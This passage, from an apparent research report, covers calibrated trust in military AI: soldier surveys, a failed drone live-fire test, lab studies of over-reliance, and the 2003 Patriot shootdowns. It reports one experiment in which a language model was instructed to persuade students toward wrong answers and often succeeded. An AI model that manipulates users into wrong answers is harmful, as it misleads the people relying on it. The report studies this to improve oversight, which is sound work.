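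The split between functionality and danger in the new questionnaire looks similar, and it makes sense for a weapon. A soldier may correctly expect the drone to find most enemy fighters and also correctly fear that it will drop something on her. A single score would average these two judgments and hide both. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a slide presentation of the work at an industry conference in March 2025, lists only the functionality and danger factors and quotes a soldier's advice to engineers: "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me".

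### Live fire, and what broke

The live-fire event came closest to a test of calibration. Eighteen soldiers trained with the drone, then used it to drop training rounds over static targets. They were in three groups, which had different levels of success. If their trust was calibrated, soldiers whose drone usually succeeded should have come to trust it more than those whose drone often failed. The researchers also surveyed everyone before and after training, so they could account for differences in initial trust.

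The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The quadruped also malfunctioned. The team had planned for the robot to fire live rounds at static targets, but only four of the team's six soldiers managed to zero the weapon (adjust its aim to match where the rounds land) and complete a round of practice.

Mezzacappa and colleagues called the loss of the drones "an important data point on Soldier trust". The breakdowns are evidence about trustworthiness, and a soldier who rates a drone lower after watching it break may be calibrating well. But they make the groups harder to compare, because soldiers who were supposed to experience a successful drone may also have seen or heard that it broke. The paper doesn't report the success rate each group experienced, how many drops each completed, or any group's trust scores.

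Even without the breakdowns, the groups were small, with six soldiers each if they were equal. An ordinary statistical test on two groups of six has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 1.8 standard deviations. That is roughly the gap between online readers of favorable and unfavorable descriptions in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. The event could therefore have shown whether soldiers notice a drastic difference in performance, but it would probably have missed a moderate one.

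The program's main strength is its participants. Soldiers who have carried a drone through three weeks of mock battles, or watched one break, know things about it that online volunteers sorting pictures of bullets don't. Few researchers get such access, and it partly accounts for the small groups. More seriously, the paper never compares trust with measured reliability, so it doesn't yet report calibration. Neither the laboratory nor any other CaTE partner appears to have published such a comparison since.

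### What soldiers say they would need

In separate surveys, the laboratory asked soldiers what they would need before using autonomous weapons. Eighty-eight people answered a free-text questionnaire about lethal systems, 140 rated statements about robots on the battlefield, and two groups, of 22 and 10, stated how confident an AI would have to be before they acted. Their attitudes ranged from never using such a weapon to letting the AI identify, target and attack. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, which describes a survey experiment outside CaTE, also found that service members can be skeptical of operating alongside AI, contrary to the assumption that they trust it automatically.

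On average, soldiers required 70 to 80 percent confidence in an identification before acting on it. A soldier who acts only at 75 percent or above in effect treats acting on a false identification as three times as bad as dismissing a true one. But the averages cover several stages of an attack, and a soldier may want more certainty before firing than before taking a closer look.

In their free-text answers, soldiers set stricter standards. They wanted at least 90 percent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 percent for friendly forces and civilians. A soldier who requires 100 percent can refuse a drone that she correctly expects to be right 95 percent of the time without undertrusting it.

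Soldiers also judged the whole weapon, including its battery, ruggedness and network connection, not just the AI. A low score on a trust questionnaire could therefore reflect a battery that dies in the cold. Mezzacappa and colleagues recommended that future surveys ask about specific functions of specific systems after hands-on use, which would help separate trust in the AI from trust in the rest of the weapon.

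Even then, stated opinions have limits. *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers* (Cheng, 2025), another study from the laboratory, had 20 soldiers try several hand controllers for a robotic vehicle. For gunnery, they preferred one controller but performed better with another. The result is a reason to record what soldiers do with a weapon as well as what they think of it, although preference isn't the same as trust.

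The information soldiers asked for would help with both. They wanted to know how a system tells friend from foe, how often it had succeeded and failed on similar missions, and how it had performed in independent tests under adverse conditions.

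## What experiments and accidents outside CaTE show

Researchers outside CaTE have compared people's trust in systems with the systems' performance since the early 1990s. Their experiments show that people can usually tell a reliable system from an unreliable one, but often adjust their trust too little or too late. Quick feedback about whether the system was right often helps, though soldiers in battle may never get it.

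### What researchers knew by 2023

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey for the large human-computer interaction conference CHI, reviews 96 papers that tried to calibrate people's trust, selected from more than 1,000. It excludes studies that only raised or lowered trust without comparing it with what the system could do.

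Before people used the system, some experimenters trained them or told them about its limits. Others displayed confidence levels, warnings or explanations during use, or gave feedback afterwards. A third group tried to repair trust after a failure, for instance by having the system apologize.

Most of the studies measured calibration by checking whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. This test is weak because a soldier who rates her trust in a drone 7 out of 7 at noon and 6 at dusk would pass it, even if 6 is far too high for dusk. Some researchers calculated the correlation between trust and reliability instead, but a correlation can be perfect even when everyone's trust is too high by the same amount.

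Eighteen papers compared people's behavior with the best possible behavior. In one, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could either check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. Because the experimenters rewarded both speed and accuracy, they could work out how many images a participant should delegate, given the aid's reliability. Delegating 18 images might then count as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. Wischnewski and colleagues pointed out that even this measure is ambiguous, because someone may delegate more images just to save effort.

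The results suggest that people notice differences in reliability but respond to them imperfectly. Some studies found that participants overtrusted poor systems and undertrusted good ones, which Lee and See called poor resolution. In one experiment, people judged a system less reliable if it had dropped from perfect to 80 percent reliability than if it had been at 80 percent throughout. People also tended to lose trust in a whole system when part of it failed. A soldier whose drone misidentifies a shepherd might therefore stop trusting its navigation as well.

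No remedy worked consistently. Showing people the system's confidence helped in several experiments, but it sometimes added to their workload, and it led to overtrust when the displayed information was unreliable. One promising method was to warn people only when they were relying on the system too much or too little. People who received these warnings did better than people who constantly saw information about the system's performance.

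The survey also found no field studies among the 96 papers, and only eight laboratory studies that explicitly recruited experts. Participants usually had little to lose. The evidence from 2023 can therefore help researchers choose what to test with soldiers, but it is a weak basis for predicting what soldiers will do.

### Learning from confidence scores and feedback

People can learn to correct a misleading confidence display if they find out each time whether the system was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 online participants a one-second animation of colored dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which color had the most dots and a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback on each of 50 trials. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful clue.

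The AI was right half the time, but the meaning of its confidence scores varied between groups. One group had an overconfident AI, which was right only half the time when it gave a score of 75 percent. These participants accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers at first but only 19 percent in the last ten trials, when 87 percent of their judgments were correct. Participants with an underconfident AI did about as well.

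Participants had much more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Accuracy in that group reached only 69 percent, and 44 percent of its members never really learned the pattern. A soldier could probably learn that her drone's "90 percent" means about 70, but she might not learn in time that its most confident identifications at dusk are its least accurate. The experiment also made learning unusually easy, because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones very clearly and feedback was immediate.

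Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens without feedback. In the third of four experiments, 420 students answered questions on science and logic and then received advice on five of them from a language model. Some had a conversation with the model, while others saw only a one-line hint. For each student, the advice on the first four questions was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it was wrong for everyone and contradicted a correct answer that students had given with 95 percent confidence on average.

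The table shows how many students in the conversation groups adopted that wrong answer.

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no statistically detectable difference to how much students relied on it. With feedback, students relied much more on the model that had been right, as calibration requires. But this time the model was wrong, and two-thirds of them followed it. Their accurate knowledge of its record gave them no way to recognize its first mistake.

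Across all conditions, students were more likely to adopt the wrong answer after a conversation (42 percent) than after a hint (17 percent). A drone that draws a box around a figure is more like the hint, and a planning assistant that answers a commander's questions is more like the conversation. The students had no financial reason to be accurate, and the researchers had told the model to persuade them, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary errors in military systems.

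The finding about feedback matters more for training. After a real strike, a platoon may never learn whether the person it targeted was a fighter. On a range or in a simulation, instructors know the answer and can tell soldiers immediately. They could also insert some convincing errors after the system has been right all morning.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

When a system explains itself to help people judge it, the explanation can also make a wrong answer look well supported.

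*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants got no feedback.

| What Theta provided | Participants agreed when it was right | Participants agreed when it was wrong |
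|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. But the effect was modest, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

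Explanations did help when they contained a visible contradiction. Some participants saw Theta answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then give population figures that work out at about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself in this way and 83.3 percent when it was consistent. Evidently, the useful explanations gave people something to check. A second camera angle may therefore help the soldier more than a caption stating that the figure "moves like a fighter".

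*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Participants were right 49.8 percent of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing its explanation, although their confidence had increased. The AI's stated accuracy was about 76 percent, so participants also failed to use much of its help.

### Identifying friendly and enemy aircraft

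Two experiments with a military task suggest that the effect of experience with AI on people's reliance on it depends on how much experience they have. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice presented as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

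The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpreted this as overconfidence among people who know a little. The pattern fits that explanation, but the estimates include switches after both good and bad advice. They therefore measure reliance on AI and don't directly measure automation bias, which is excessive reliance on a machine.

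*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the original sample aged 25 or under. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages are of all trials, including those where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as performance in practice rounds.

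This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after language models had become familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct during practice compared with the public's 52 percent. The statistical adjustment reduces this problem but doesn't remove every other difference between the groups.

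Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concluded that reducing overreliance does not automatically reduce underreliance. The conclusion is plausible, but the 45 percent figure is doubtful because they counted anyone who did not switch after correct advice as rejecting it. They reported 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 expected if they included every easy round with AI advice. Many of the apparent rejections may therefore come from cadets who already had the right answer and agreed with the AI.

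The cadets did respond to information about testing, switching in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained and in 4.6 percent when testing was described as still under way. The public barely distinguished between the two. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the description. The cadets' response to the description was sensible, but the experiment could not show whether they would notice if it was false.

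### When people distrust a system and follow it anyway

Stated trust and reliance differed most in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues. Students who had been told four times that the model was wrong rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61 percent of them had adopted its answer to the last question. They knew little about that question, so some would have changed their minds anyway. The researchers put the share expected by chance at about 40 percent.

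In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated the consistently wrong model as making more errors than the consistently right one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), but followed the two almost equally often (89 and 90 percent of the time). Judged by a questionnaire alone, these students would have seemed somewhat calibrated, although their decisions were not.

Other studies find a weak link between trust and reliance, or none. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust in a conversational AI, and only trust in its competence significantly predicted reliance. The link was weak, with a standardized coefficient of 0.21, compared with 0.48 for people's opinion before the conversation. Among the cadets and the public, general beliefs about AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. General beliefs are a less direct test, because someone can be enthusiastic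 about AI and still doubt a particular aircraft identifier.

People's accounts of their own caution need checking for the same reason. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, found from the answers of 192 people that false outputs led them to vary their trust with the situation and the stakes rather than reject language models altogether. That sounds like good calibration, but students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described AI as shallow and weak at mathematics while relying on it heavily, partly because asking an AI was socially easier than asking an expert.

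A newer questionnaire is meant to account for context by having people assess a particular machine doing a particular job. It measures what Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, call "responsivity", or how well a machine supports people's needs beyond its basic function. For example, respondents judge whether the machine detects when they have missed something, how often it does so and how much that matters for the task.

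In a simulated intelligence assignment, 110 members of the public searched hundreds of news documents for a terrorist threat, with help from either a more responsive or a less responsive language model. In the initial results, which the researchers labelled pilot data, the more responsive model received higher scores, and its scores varied less. Wording the questions for the specific task also made them easier to interpret.

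The questionnaire passed a basic test by detecting a difference that the researchers had built in. They did not report how large the difference was, or whether scores predicted trust, reliance or success at finding the threat. They listed the links with trust and performance as questions to investigate. A model that is attentive and wrong might well score highly, so the questionnaire does not yet measure calibration.

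For a program like CaTE, these results make a questionnaire a poor substitute for observing decisions. Porter and Fealing's finding that TOAST scores did not predict reliance under changing stakes supports this. Testers could instead record the soldier's own identification, show her the drone's, which would sometimes be deliberately wrong, and then record her final decision. Her first answer matters because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains, a person who agrees with an AI may simply have reached the same conclusion already. A questionnaire could then help explain the result. If a soldier follows a drone that she says she distrusts, the cause may be time pressure or her orders, and a lecture on the drone's limits is unlikely to change her behavior much.

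### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and defaulting to the automated settings was established practice in the crews' organization.

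The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published in 2004, identified several contributing causes. Patriot had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Patriot's criteria for such missiles were much too broad for the threat from Iraq because they covered missiles from around the world. The Tornado did not answer Patriot's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew had less information from other units.

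The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognizing generic threats, spent little time on spotting false alarms, and taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It likewise criticized the identification equipment, poor information sharing between air-defense systems, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software.

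Overtrust is part of the explanation. The crew acted on a false classification, and more doubt might have given the Tornado enough time. Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, so most alarms could well have been false, as in the earlier drone example. A crew that understood this would have had good reason to question an isolated alarm.

The most defensible reading is that bad design and missing information created the danger, while doctrine and training removed a chance to stop it. Overtrust was partly a product of the training, and it does not explain why the alarm occurred, why the aircraft failed to identify itself or why the crew lacked a second source of information. The crew also could not simply wait until they were certain, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for them.

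Crews can also trust machines too little, so telling them to trust machines less would be the wrong general lesson. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

### Who has to fix bad calibration

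Critics can object that a program about operators' trust makes operators responsible for faults in the machine. If the problem is overtrust, the obvious remedy is to retrain the soldier, while the company that sold the system can leave it unchanged. Kahn and colleagues give this objection some support when they describe automation bias as "primarily a human factors and training issue", although they also argue that senior commanders would be at fault if they instructed soldiers, through their procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted.

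Calibration depends on both the person and the system, so changing either can improve it. Makers can narrow the classification criteria, correct the confidence scores or provide evidence a soldier can check in the time available. Commanders can change a rule that requires the soldier to fire early. The adaptive warnings in the 2023 survey, for example, fit the system to its user.

That answers the objection to the concept, but not the objection to a program that measures only soldiers. If a platoon's trust is too high at dusk, a trust score cannot show whether the soldiers ignored a clear warning or never received one. To find out, testers would have to record what the system displayed, what the soldiers were taught and how much time they had to decide. In the Patriot case, testers with that record would have examined the classification criteria and the training syllabus before the crew.
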